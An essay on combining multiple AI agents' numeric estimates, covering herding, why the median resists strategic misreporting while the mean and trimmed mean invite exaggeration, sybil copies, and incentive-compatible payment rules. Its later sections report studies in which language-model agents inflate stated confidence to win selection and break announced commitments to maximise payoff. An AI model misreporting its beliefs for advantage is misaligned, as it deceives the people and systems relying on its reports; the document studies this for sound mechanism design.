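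Of the 45 human groups in which everyone posted a message, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The matching agent groups reached it 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode, gaps of 34 and 44 percentage points. A second comparison, based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups, gave almost the same gaps. The raw gaps across all 100 groups were larger, at 62 and 72 points, but about a fifth of the people never posted a message, and their unchanged answers counted as disagreement.

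Shao then replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words so that agents could not recall the famous solution. Groups in reasoning mode still agreed 98.7% of the time, but the share that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 12% to 74%.

A further test on the original puzzle separates the effect of discussion from the agents' tendency to think alike. When chat-mode agents could not see one another's messages, 31% of groups gave identical answers, and about one in seven of those answers was wrong. When they could see the messages, 87% of groups agreed, and more than a third of the agreed answers were wrong. Discussion increased both correct and wrong agreement, but wrong agreement grew proportionally more. In reasoning mode, 91% of groups agreed without seeing any messages, so most agreement in that mode did not come from discussion.

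These answers were sets of cards, not estimates, and most of the evidence comes from one model on one puzzle. Still, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* supports the same conclusion with 13 models. In that 2026 study, every model moved away from its independent judgment after seeing others' recommendations, and the average shift was larger than people's in an earlier experiment with different materials. A system that treats close agreement as a sign of confidence should therefore measure agreement among the estimates agents gave before they talked.

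## Agents that know which rule will be applied

An agent with a stake in the result can take the rule into account when it chooses which estimate to report. For instance, a seller's agent and a buyer's agent valuing the same house may have goals that favor different prices, regardless of what each estimates the house is worth.

A game with five agents illustrates how the rules differ. The agents have targets of 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90, and each reports a number from 0 to 100. Each agent's only goal is to bring the result as close as possible to its target. If all five report their targets, the mean is 52, while the median and the trimmed mean that drops one report at each end are both 50.

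### Why misreporting does not pay under the median

If the other agents report 20, 40, 50 and 90, the agent whose target is 60 can only produce a median from 40 to 50. A report below 40 gives 40, a report above 50 gives 50, and any report from 40 to 50 is itself the median. Reporting 60 gives 50, the closest it can get to its target.

The same argument works for any odd number of agents. Let a ≤ b be the two middle reports of the other agents. When one more agent reports x, the median is

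- a, if x is below a;
- x, if x lies from a to b;
- b, if x is above b.

The agent can only choose a result between a and b. If its target t lies in that range, reporting t produces t. If t is above b, reporting t produces b, and if t is below a, it produces a. Reporting t therefore gives the available result closest to t whatever the other agents report, so the agent doesn't need to guess their targets or trust their honesty.

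The proof requires only that the agent's preference be single-peaked, meaning that of two results on the same side of its target, the agent prefers the nearer one. The agent doesn't have to dislike errors in both directions equally, so one that minds a result 10 too high far more than a result 10 too low still has no reason to misreport.

Colluding does not help either. To push the median above 50, at least one of the agents with targets of 20, 40 and 50 would have to report more than 50, and that agent would be worse off. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that, with single-peaked preferences, any rule that resists manipulation by individuals also resists manipulation by groups.

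Hervé Moulin described all such rules in 1980. *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2024) states his theorem that a rule that treats n agents alike is strategyproof if and only if it returns the median of their targets and n + 1 fixed numbers, called phantoms. If one phantom is infinitely low and another infinitely high, the two cancel out, leaving n − 1. For five agents, two phantoms at 0 and two at 100 give the ordinary median. Four phantoms at 0 give the lowest report, which would be 20 in the game. No choice of phantoms gives the mean, so the mean is not strategyproof.

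With an even number of agents, the usual convention of averaging the two middle reports breaks the guarantee. Without the agent that wants 90, the honest reports are 20, 40, 50 and 60, and their median is 45. If the agent that wants 50 reports 60 instead, the two middle reports are 40 and 60, and the result is the 50 it wants. Always taking the lower of the two middle reports restores the guarantee. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* points out that a rule that picks any fixed position in the ordered list is strategyproof.

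An agent can't gain by misreporting under a strategyproof rule, but it may still misreport. The agent that wants 90 gets the same result from any report of 50 or more. If all five agents report 7, the median is 7 and no single agent can change it, so none gains by switching to its target.

### Exaggeration under the mean

Under the mean, any agent that is unhappy with the result can move it by changing its report. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out the Nash equilibria that result. A Nash equilibrium is a set of reports from which no agent can gain by changing its own report alone.

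Suppose the agents start with honest reports and then take turns, each choosing the report that brings the mean closest to its target:

| Agent's target | Its new report | Mean afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (all honest) | | 52 |
| 20 | 0 | 48 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 60 | 100 | 58 |
| 90 | 100 | 60 |
| 20 and 40, second turn | 0 and 0 | 60 |
| 50, second turn | 50 | 50 |
| 60 and 90, second turn | 100 and 100 | 50 |

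The reports are now 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100. The agents that want 20 and 40 would like a lower result but can't report less than 0, and those that want 60 and 90 would like a higher one but can't report more than 100. The agent that wants 50 has that result. As Li and colleagues observe, agents that take turns like this need to see only one another's latest reports, not their targets.

To prove that an equilibrium always exists, they use a potential function, a single quantity that falls whenever any agent improves its own position. Let agent i have target tᵢ and report xᵢ, let x̄ be the mean, and measure each agent's loss by (x̄ − tᵢ)². The function is

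φ = x̄² − (2/n)(t₁x₁ + … + tₙxₙ).

If agent i alone changes its report, φ changes by the same amount as that agent's loss does. Reports can only range from 0 to 100, so φ has a minimum, and at the minimum no agent can reduce its loss by changing only its own report.

It also follows that if the targets are all different, at most one agent reports a number strictly between the extremes. An agent with such a report could still move the mean slightly up or down, so it would keep its report only if the mean already equaled its target. This can be true of only one agent because no two share a target.

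The agent in the middle usually has to misreport too. In the example, it could honestly report 50 only because the other four reports happened to average 50. With targets of 70, 80, 85, 90 and 95, the equilibrium reports are 0, 100, 100, 100 and 100, and their mean is 80. The agent that wants 80 gets it only by reporting 100. Honest reports would have given a mean of 84 and a median of 85.

We can find the equilibrium result without working out the reports. With five agents, it is the median of nine numbers, the five targets and four phantoms (20, 40, 60 and 80). The phantoms are the means when one, two, three or four agents report 100 and the rest report 0. In the second game, the nine numbers are 20, 40, 60, 70, 80, 80, 85, 90 and 95, so the result is 80.

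The equilibrium of the mean is therefore the result that one of Moulin's strategyproof rules would give, the median with evenly spaced phantoms. A designer who accepts that result could use this median directly. Honest reports would then be in the agents' interest, and the designer would learn their targets, whereas reports of 0, 100, 100, 100 and 100 reveal almost nothing about them. According to *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021), Freeman and colleagues proved that, in a simple budget problem, this median is the only strategyproof rule that is continuous and proportional and treats all agents the same.

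The result under the mean also depends on the limits of the scale. If agents could report numbers from 0 to 200, the phantoms would be 40, 80, 120 and 160, and the result in the first game would rise from 50 to 60 even though the agents' targets were the same. With no limits, agents with different targets would keep reporting more extreme numbers to counter one another and never reach an equilibrium. Strategic agents, as well as wild guesses, can therefore distort the mean when the question is open-ended, such as one about a price.

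Li and colleagues solve the case where agents know only their own targets, which are equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale from 0 to 100. With five agents, an agent whose target is t reports 0 if t is at most 40, 100 if t is at least 60, and 5t − 200 in between. It exaggerates by a factor of five because its report has only a fifth of the weight in the mean. Agents in larger groups exaggerate more, and with n agents each reports an extreme with probability 1 − 1/n.

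The agents in the first game would make the same reports as before. In the second game, all five targets are above 60 and each agent expects the others' reports to average 50, so every agent reports 100. The result is 100, which is higher than any of them wanted. Five targets of at least 60 would occur only about 1% of the time if targets were spread evenly, but agents that share a model or a client may well have similar targets.

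### Trimming does not remove the incentive

A trimmed mean seems to punish exaggeration, because it drops the most extreme reports. In the first game, honest reports give a trimmed mean of 50. Now the agent that wants 60 reports 100. The ordered reports are 20, 40, 50, 90 and 100, the rule drops 20 and 100, and the result is

(40 + 50 + 90)/3 = 60.

The rule dropped the exaggerated report. When the reports were honest, it dropped the report of 90, which now counts because the higher, exaggerated report was dropped in its place.

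In *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) analysed the game for every amount of trimming. Any trimmed mean has many Nash equilibria in which all agents report the same number and none can change the result alone, so they used strong equilibria, in which no group of agents can gain by changing their reports together. They found that in these equilibria, unless the rule trims all the way to the median, every agent whose target differs from the result reports an extreme, as under the plain mean.

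Trimming changes the result more than it changes the reports. With one report dropped at each end, the phantoms for five agents are 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100. The table uses targets of 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 from one of their examples, converted to a scale of 100:

| Rule | Honest result | Equilibrium result | Total distance from targets | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 39 | 40 | 145 | 45 |
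| Trimmed mean | 35 | 33.3 | 138 | 52 |
| Median | 25 | 25 | 130 | 60 |

More trimming moves the equilibrium away from the centre of the scale and toward the middle target. The agents do better on average, but the worst-placed agent does worse. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (2023), the published version, reports this trade-off as a general result. A designer who wants a moderate compromise might reasonably prefer the mean, even though agents exaggerate under it.

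Louis and colleagues then tested the theory on 135 students in Cyprus, who played in groups of five for about 80 rounds. Each student had a starting point between 1 and 100 and earned more the closer the group's result was to it. Under both the mean and the trimmed mean, most reports were at the ends of the scale. The trimmed mean's results were on average 6.3 points from the predicted equilibrium and 9.4 points from what honest reports would have produced. Under the median, results were 2.3 points from the middle starting point, compared with 17 under the mean.

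Trimming made students with extreme starting points somewhat more honest, but not by enough to offset its effect on the result. The experiment also made it easier for students to reach the equilibrium the theory predicts, because they knew everyone's starting point, watched the others' votes change live, and could revise their own until time ran out. Agents that each send one report without seeing the others' reports have less chance to find it.

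### When an agent wants something other than a close result

Whether the median removes the incentive to misreport depends on what agents want. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) recommends the median for ratings and notes that misreporting never helps "as long as one's only goal" is to bring the median closer to one's own rating.

An agent can gain by misreporting to a median if its preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose the five numbers are proposed budgets, and the agent that wants 90 represents a bridge project. A budget of 90 pays for the bridge, 50 pays for half a bridge, and 40 would cancel the project and free the money for something useful. The agent therefore likes 90 best but prefers 40 to 50. If it reports 90, the median is 50. If it reports 0 instead, the reports are 0, 20, 40, 50 and 60, and the median is 40, which it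 prefers.

An agent may also want the rule to select its own report. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied people who rate a language model's answers during training and want the system to adopt their feedback. For agents with this goal, honest reporting is not always the best strategy under the median. In the five-agent game, the agent that wants 60 is never the median if it reports honestly. It becomes the median if it reports 49, although this moves the result from 50 to 49, further from its target.

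Hao and Duan show that when every agent reasons this way, all the reports converge on one arbitrary number. If all five agents report 7, each has an equal chance of being selected, and an agent that reports a different number has none. The reports then give no information about what the agents think. A system that displays the winning agent's name, or pays the agent whose number it uses, could create this incentive by accident.

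Rewards for agreeing with the group have a similar effect. If a system rewards agents for being close to the final median, the agent that wants 90 may do best to report 50. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) examine a common method that infers each worker's reliability from agreement with the others. Workers can gain weight under this method by siding with the majority, even when they have no accurate information.

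The later paper no longer describes the median as untruthful and instead cites Moulin's theorem. The two verdicts are compatible because they concern agents with different goals. The theorem covers agents whose goal is a result near their target, while the 2024 proof covers agents whose goal is to be selected.

Scoring agents against real outcomes avoids rewarding them for agreeing with the majority, but a poorly chosen scoring formula can still reward them for misreporting their beliefs. In Hao and Duan's example, a worker receives a weight of 1 for reporting a probability within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from reporting 60%, but 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from reporting 80%.

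Their own mechanism multiplies each worker's weight by 1 minus a small multiple of the squared error. If a worker believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is smallest when q = p. Honesty then earns the most weight. However, the combined forecast is a weighted mean, so an agent that also wants to move today's result still has a reason to exaggerate. The proof covers only agents that care about their future weight. The system must also learn the outcomes eventually, which a panel that grades essays never does.

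Finally, the median may be only an input to something else. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers people who compare a model's outputs and care about how the trained model behaves. In the worst case, one strategic person can make an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody. Without further assumptions, any fully strategyproof method with k people can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. The paper's alternative takes medians of estimated preferences. It is only approximately strategyproof, because it estimates each person's preferences from a limited number of comparisons, and it requires a restrictive assumption about which behaviours the model can learn.

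### Extra copies of an agent

Moulin's theorem takes the number of agents as fixed. With software agents, one owner can often add more. Suppose the owner of the agent that wants 90 adds copies that also report 90, while everyone else stays honest:

| Extra copies | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 50 |
| 1 | 58.3 | 55 |
| 2 | 62.9 | 60 |
| 3 | 66.3 | 75 |
| 4 | 68.9 | 90 |

None of these reports is a lie about the target. With four extra copies, the owner has five of nine reports and controls the median completely. The mean shifts more gradually, though the copies could move it further by exaggerating.

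*Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs* (Nehama, Todo and Yokoo, 2018) defines a rule as false-name-proof if no agent can gain by submitting more than one report. Returning the lowest report is false-name-proof, because an agent that wants a higher result cannot raise the minimum by adding reports, and the agent with the lowest target already has the result it wants. According to the survey *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021), this rule has the best worst-case guarantee of any false-name-proof rule on a line, for both the total and the largest distance between the result and the agents' targets.

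Using the lowest report can still give poor results. In the first game it returns 20, and the total distance from the targets is 160 instead of the median's 90. Nehama and colleagues warn that false-name-proof rules can give results extremely far from almost every agent. The lowest report resists copies, but it lacks the median's protection against corrupted agents, since a single failed agent that returns 0 sets the result to 0.

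If the designer knows who owns which agents, a better remedy is to replace each owner's reports with their median. *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces* (2020) does this for owners who can misreport, duplicate or hide the locations they control, then applies one of Moulin's rules to the medians. In the table, the owner's five reports of 90 would count as one, and the result would be 50 again.

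The owners of agents can be hard to identify. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They could trace its more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 agents each.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that the same set of reports can come either from copies of one source or from independent sources that happen to agree, so the reports alone are not enough to tell which. Bara also tested a program that merges similar reports, using documents whose origins were known. The average number of groups it found changed by 1.4 when the apparent similarity of the reports was changed, but by only 0.04 when the number of real sources changed fourfold. Such a filter could merge honest agents that agree and miss copies that an owner has told to vary their wording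 or numbers slightly.

### Several numbers at once

*Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) notes that when reports are lists of numbers, taking the median of each number separately remains strategyproof for agents that want the result close to their own list. The geometric median resists corrupted reports well but is not strategyproof. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) shows that an agent can't strengthen its report's pull on the geometric median by exaggerating, but can gain by changing the direction of that pull.

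For example, suppose two judges score an essay's accuracy and clarity at (30, 40) and (70, 40), and a third wants the combined score to be (70, 80). If the third judge honestly reports (70, 80), the geometric median is about (61.5, 48.5), which is 32.7 from its target. If it reports (58, 50) instead, the geometric median is that same point, which is 32.3 from its target. The gain is small, but it gives a judge with a stake in the grade a reason to misreport.

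When quantities are related, their separate medians may not fit together, as in Dietrich and List's example of output per worker, number of workers and total output. They prove that no rule can avoid both inconsistency and manipulation without giving up another desirable property. In their definition, an agent can manipulate a quantity if it can move the group's figure for that quantity toward its own by misreporting any of its figures.

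Dietrich and List show that if a rule accepts every consistent set of individual estimates and no agent can manipulate it, it must have two properties. It must set the group's figure for each quantity using only the agents' estimates of that quantity, and that figure must stay the same if an agent changes its estimate to match it. The median has both properties, but the mean has only the first. If half the agents say 10 and half say 20, the mean is 15, but it rises when one of the agents that said 10 switches to 15.

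Their next theorem applies when three or more quantities constrain one another, so that a set of figures can be contradictory even though every smaller part of it is possible. In that case, no rule with those two properties can also

- accept every consistent set of individual estimates;
- always return a consistent result;
- treat all agents alike;
- treat any two complete sets of estimates alike when the group divides between them.

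Since resistance to manipulation requires both properties, no rule can combine it with these four conditions.

One way out is to pool only some of the quantities and calculate the rest. Dietrich and List's three experts give these figures:

| | Output per worker (€) | Workers (million) | Total output (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 | 3,393 |
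| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 | 2,756 |

Multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives a consistent total of €2,756 billion, and no expert can manipulate either median.

An expert can still manipulate the calculated total. Suppose Expert 1 believes total output is €2,900 billion. If it reports 27.36 million workers instead of 25 million, its figure becomes the median, and the calculated total rises to €2,900 billion. This moves the group's number of workers further from what Expert 1 believes, so the false report benefits Expert 1 only if it cares more about the total. Dietrich and List add that the result depends on which quantities the designer chooses to pool, and in a complex system such as the climate there may be no natural choice.

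The median is also consistent when the agents rank in the same order on every quantity, allowing for ties. The same agent is then in the middle on each one, and the median returns that agent's complete set of figures. The three experts don't rank this way, because Expert 2 has the lowest output per worker and the highest number of workers.

The rescaled medians that Metaculus uses for multiple-choice questions can also be manipulated. Suppose three bots give options A, B and C probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The medians are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the first bot reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) instead, the medians become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and rescaling raises A from 0.4 to 0.44, closer to the bot's own figure of 0.5, although its report for A hasn't changed.

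### Honest targets and accurate estimates

Even when every condition holds, the median only gives agents a reason to reveal their targets, which may differ from their beliefs. If a seller's agent thinks a house is worth 50 but wants a price of 90, it has a reason to report 90. To get the agent's estimate of the value, the designer would have to make the agent want an accurate result.

Agents that want an accurate result may still report numbers that differ from their own estimates. Louis and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Austen-Smith and Banks, who showed that jurors who all want the right verdict can have reason to vote against their own judgment. The same can happen with a median. Suppose an agent estimates 50 and knows that the other agents are well informed but usually guess too low. Its report is the median only when it falls between the two middle reports of the others. In that case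 their estimates are also close to 50, so the truth is probably higher, and the agent does better to report a little more than 50. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that learning the others' reports wouldn't change an agent's target.

When honest agents share an error, the median includes it in full. The median also ignores differences in skill. Hao and Duan prove that, even with honest reports, the median's total error can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the best worker makes no error. Learning from past outcomes which agents to trust could reduce that loss, but agents who want to protect their track records then have a new reason to misreport unless the scoring rewards honesty.

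## Whether language models misreport when it pays

In theory, agents that want the combined estimate to land near a target exaggerate under the mean and report honestly under the median. A brief search found no experiment that gives language-model agents such targets and compares their reports under the two rules. This gap matters because, as Li and colleagues point out, the mean is still the most common rule in practice when participants submit numbers.

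The experiment would be easy to run. Five agents could receive targets of 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90 and report once under each rule, then once more with no stake in the result. The last report would show how much their answers vary without an incentive. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar measure in another setting. One agent learns the true values of cells in a grid and reports values to a second agent, which picks its cells first. The measure is how often the reported values differ from the true ones.

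Other studies give indirect evidence from stated confidence, rankings and moves in games. The payoffs in these studies are only described in a prompt, so the studies test whether a model acts on interests that someone assigns to it. An agent that represents a buyer or a seller also has assigned interests.

### Inflated confidence

When several agents each offer an answer, a system may use only the answers given with the most confidence. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how this selection affects the confidence that agents report. Six agents, two each on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found web content for 200 queries. Each agent reported the probability that its own content was relevant, and the system selected the two agents that reported the highest probabilities.

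The researchers kept each agent's content, evidence and initial confidence fixed, then asked the same model to state its confidence again under different incentives. When being selected earned a reward, stated confidence was 22 percentage points higher on average than in a neutral condition (95% interval 20 to 25). Adding a reward based on the Brier score cut the increase to 7 points, but about half of the agents that had started below the cutoff for selection still moved above it.

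The Brier score no longer guarantees honesty once the agent also gains from being selected. Overstating a belief by d costs d² on average, so if selection is worth b and the score has weight η, an exaggeration that wins selection pays whenever

b > ηd².

With η = 1, an agent that believes 60% and needs just over 70% to win a place loses only about 0.01 by exaggerating. A larger η narrows the range in which exaggerating benefits the agent, but an agent close enough to the cutoff always gains from it. The same problem arises in any system that weights estimates by stated confidence.

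Understating confidence benefits an agent much less often. In the theoretical model of *The Confidence Game* (2026), an agent gains by reporting low confidence on an easy task only if the user treats low confidence as at least as good a sign as high confidence. Honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks, so the user can do this only if at most half of the agents are honest.

### Audited pivot scoring

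Zhou and colleagues propose a payment rule that removes the reason to exaggerate. It works as follows:

1. Each agent submits an answer that it can no longer change, then reports the probability r that the answer is relevant.
2. The system selects the agents with the highest reports. Each selected agent's place has a fixed value x, and an agent without a place has x = 0.
3. The system deducts whatever benefit selection itself brings, such as exposure.
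4. It charges each selected agent for displacing others. The charge is the total value the other agents would have had without that agent, judged by their own reports, minus the value they have with it.
5. It checks each answer with probability ε, including answers it did not select. If it checks an answer, it pays the agent [xy + η(1 − (r − y)²)]/ε, where y is 1 if the answer is relevant and 0 if not.

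Dividing by ε makes up, on average, for the answers that the system does not check.

Suppose there is one place, worth 1, and η = 1. Agent A believes its answer has a 60% chance of being relevant, and agent B reports 70%. If A reports 60%, B gets the place and A pays no charge. If A reports 75%, it takes the place and gains an expected 0.60, but pays 0.70 for displacing B. It also loses 0.15², or 0.0225, on the Brier score, so exaggerating lowers its expected payoff by about 0.12.

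An older rule, compensated proper scoring, deducts the benefit of being selected and rewards agents by their Brier score, but doesn't penalize them for displacing others. Agents still do best by reporting honestly under this rule, but A would lose only 0.0225 by exaggerating. The extra penalty in audited pivot scoring therefore matters only for agents that miscalculate.

The tests of these rules used two kinds of help. In one, a calculator listed the expected payoff of every allowed report, and the model chose which one to submit. In the other, a program submitted the report with the highest payoff.

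| Who chose the report | What the agent was paid for | Average distance from initial belief | Crossed the cutoff | Same selection as honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | nothing | 18.5 points | 0% | – |
| Model alone | selection | 38.7 | 95.8% | – |
| Model alone | selection and Brier score | 22.5 | 51.6% | – |
| Model with calculator | selection and Brier score | 32.5 | 75.3% | 0% |
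| Model with calculator | compensated proper scoring | 0.7 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Model with calculator | audited pivot scoring | 1.4 | 0.8% | 85.5% |
| Program | selection and Brier score | 35.4 | – | 0% |
| Program | audited pivot scoring | 0.1 | – | 99.2% |

Stated confidence is unstable. In the first row, just asking again moved a typical report by 18.5 points. The 0% beside it is puzzling, because changes that large should sometimes cross a cutoff by chance.

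The calculator made the models' reports nearly honest under the two rules that reward honesty. Under the flawed rule, it made them less honest, and they moved almost as far from the models' beliefs as the program's reports did from its own. Without the calculator, the models had probably exaggerated less than would have maximized their reward. If so, stronger models that can do the calculation themselves may exploit a flawed rule more fully, so honest reports from today's agents would be poor evidence that a rule is safe.

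The results provide less evidence about audited pivot scoring itself. Zhou and colleagues did not test either honest rule on models without a calculator, and the calculator's table already accounted for the agent's initial belief, so the model mainly had to pick the best row. With real models, the simpler rule reproduced the honest selection 7 percentage points more often (95% interval 1.5 to 12.5). The advantage of the pivot charge appears mostly in simulation. When the researchers added random errors to the program's payoff estimates, its reports changed the selection 11.2% of the time with the charge and 18.6% without it.

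The guarantee also assumes that the system has the exact value of selection to each agent, that agents do not collude, and that they maximize only their average payoff. The last assumption is harder to satisfy when checks are rare, because payments vary more. With a 10% chance of checking each answer, the system checks none of the six answers in more than half of all rounds, and the variance of payments is 15 to 30 times as high as when it checks every answer.

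Honest reports can also be inaccurate. The agents' initial beliefs had a Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. A procedure that let agents revise their beliefs together improved the score to 0.198, but the quality of the selected web results fell. The payment rule can recover what an agent believes, but the designer still has to check whether the belief is accurate.

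### A bias that comes from simulation

Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, reports a much larger distortion, but among five simulated agents that were not language models. The agents' beliefs about the probability of a yes/no event average 30% and have a correlation of 0.5. Each agent earns the Brier score of its own report, and the system raises an alarm if the mean report is above 30%. Over 20 rounds, the agents adjust their reports to improve their scores. Wang reports that the mean forecast was 0.375 too low by the end, and that the system missed 20.3% of the events, compared with 2.8% under honest reporting.

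A bias of −0.375 is impossible if it is the average gap between reports and beliefs. Beliefs average 0.30 and no report can be below 0, so agents can underreport by at most 0.30 on average. Wang's formula gives a bias of −0.027 for this game. Another set of simulations in the paper has a bias of about −0.35 even when beliefs are uncorrelated, although Wang attributes the bias to correlation.

The theory behind the number also has a problem, because its two assumptions can both hold only if all the agents always agree. Wang assumes that each agent is well calibrated, in which case the Brier score rewards honest reports. Wang gets a different answer by also assuming that the mean of all the beliefs is the true probability. An agent that believes 40% should then expect the others to be closer to 30%, and lower its report. But then events it considers 40% likely happen less than 40% of the time,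 so it was not calibrated. Even without calibration, agents with beliefs below 30% would raise their reports for the same reason, and the changes would cancel out on average.

Wang's remedy pays each agent for its marginal contribution, the loss from the group's decision without the agent minus the loss with it. Like the pivot charge, this payment belongs to the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) family. Wang states that it makes honesty each agent's best policy whatever the others do, and reports a bias of about zero.

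That guarantee does not carry over to a system that simply averages reports. Suppose there are two agents, and the loss is 10 for a missed event and 1 for a false alarm. One agent believes the event has a 50% chance, and the other reports 0%. If the first agent reports honestly, the mean is 25%, no alarm goes off, and the expected loss by its own belief is 5. If it reports 70%, the mean is 35%, the alarm goes off, and the expected loss falls to 0.5. Paying agents to improve a mean therefore gives them a reason to exaggerate when they think the others are wrong. In Wang's 20-round simulations, the system with these payments missed about 9 times as many events as it would have with honest reports, and with Brier scoring it missed about 19 times as many.

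In the paper's one test with a language model, Wang combined four prompts for DeepSeek V4-Pro with four conventional programs to detect network intrusions. Weighting by marginal contribution gave 77.3% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for the mean, 75.4% for the median and 78.9% for the best single program. The language model had nothing to gain or lose from the result, so the test cannot show whether it would misreport.

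### Rankings submitted to a matching rule

The most relevant evidence on strategyproof rules comes from matching, where a fixed procedure assigns people to places using the rankings they submit. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rank five options on behalf of job seekers, students or parents. The prompts gave each agent its own true ranking, everyone else's preferences and an explanation of how the procedure worked, but did not name the procedure or indicate whether honesty was the best policy.

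Under the Boston mechanism, which that city once used to assign school places, a student can get a worse place by ranking schools honestly. Suppose a student prefers school X, then Y, then Z. Each school has one place, and X prefers another applicant. If the student ranks X first, X rejects them, and in the same round Y permanently admits someone who ranked Y first. The student ends up at Z. If Y would have preferred this student to the one it admitted, the student could have got into Y by ranking it first.

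Deferred acceptance removes this risk by keeping admissions provisional until the end. A student loses nothing by trying X first, because Y can still replace the person it is holding with a later applicant it prefers. An adjusted version cancels applications that displace someone without helping the applicant. This gives some applicants better places, but an applicant can occasionally benefit from submitting a false ranking.

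| Procedure | Strategyproof | Honest rankings, models | Honest rankings, people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants choose in random order | yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Adjusted deferred acceptance | no | 87% | about 70% |
| Top trading cycles | yes | mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston | no | lowest of the five | – |

The figures for the two versions of deferred acceptance are averages over the two sets of preferences under which the adjusted version can be manipulated. The models were more honest under the strategyproof version, whereas people in the earlier experiment were more honest under the adjusted one.

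Copying out the true ranking is the easiest thing for a model to do, so high honesty alone would be weak evidence that it understood the incentives. The drop in honesty under Boston is stronger evidence because it shows that the models' reports depended on the procedure. In the Boston cases Hoshino and colleagues examined, agents that misreported often got a better match than they would have if everyone had been honest.

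Under adjusted deferred acceptance, false rankings backfired more often. The procedure is harder to follow, and in one of the sets of preferences only one particular agent could gain by misreporting. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the models misunderstood the rules or reasoned too elaborately. Their comparison is also imperfect for both procedures, because an agent's match depends on other agents' false rankings as well as its own. The right baseline is the match the agent would have had if it had reported honestly and the others' reports had stayed the same.

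Results for top trading cycles, in which participants in effect trade their priorities at different schools, are a reason for caution about relying on the median to keep agents honest. Honest reporting is always a participant's best strategy under this rule, yet Gemini misreported more often than under the adjusted rule, where honesty sometimes leaves a participant worse off. GPT showed the opposite pattern. A guarantee that misreporting never helps is not much use if the agent fails to see it. The argument for honesty under the median is short, so models may do better with it, but that is a guess. A designer could also state in the prompt that exaggeration cannot help.

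Wording alone had a small effect. Models were about four percentage points less honest when the prompt described a job market than when it described school admissions, although the problem was otherwise the same.

### Promises that someone else made

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games, such as deciding how many fish to take from a shared lake. The prompt told the model what it and the others had publicly announced, told it to maximize its payout, and asked for its actual move. The move differed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases on average, which looks like strong evidence that models misreport. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

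The researchers, however, assigned these announcements to the models, working through every possible combination, so many of the "promises" were moves that no sensible player would have announced. A model that ignored its own announcement and responded only to the others' would deviate from it half of the time in the three games with two possible moves, and five times out of six in the three games with six. The average over the six games is 66.7%, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate at every group size. Most of the other models had lower rates, so the announcements may have made them slightly less likely to deviate.

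The models took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group, but only 38.4% of the opportunities to gain at its expense. Part of this difference comes from the games, since some offer only one kind of opportunity. A second model, GPT-5.1, rated most of the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises as showing little or no awareness of breaking a promise. This is consistent with the models working out the best move and treating their announcement as irrelevant.

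The study measures whether agents' actions match their earlier statements, so it does not directly test agents that only report an estimate to a median. Still, it suggests that a model told to maximize a payoff will often do so even when that means breaking its own stated commitment. Instructing an agent to report honestly may therefore do little to prevent misreporting if the same prompt gives it a reason to exaggerate.

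### Paying agents without knowing the answer

Brier scores and audits require someone to find out the right answer eventually. Peer elicitation, also called peer prediction, avoids this requirement by rewarding an agent according to how much its reports help predict other agents' reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed an early version in 2005.

A simple version for yes/no judgments pays two agents for agreeing on the same item and subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

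payment = share of agreement on the same item − share of agreement on two different items.

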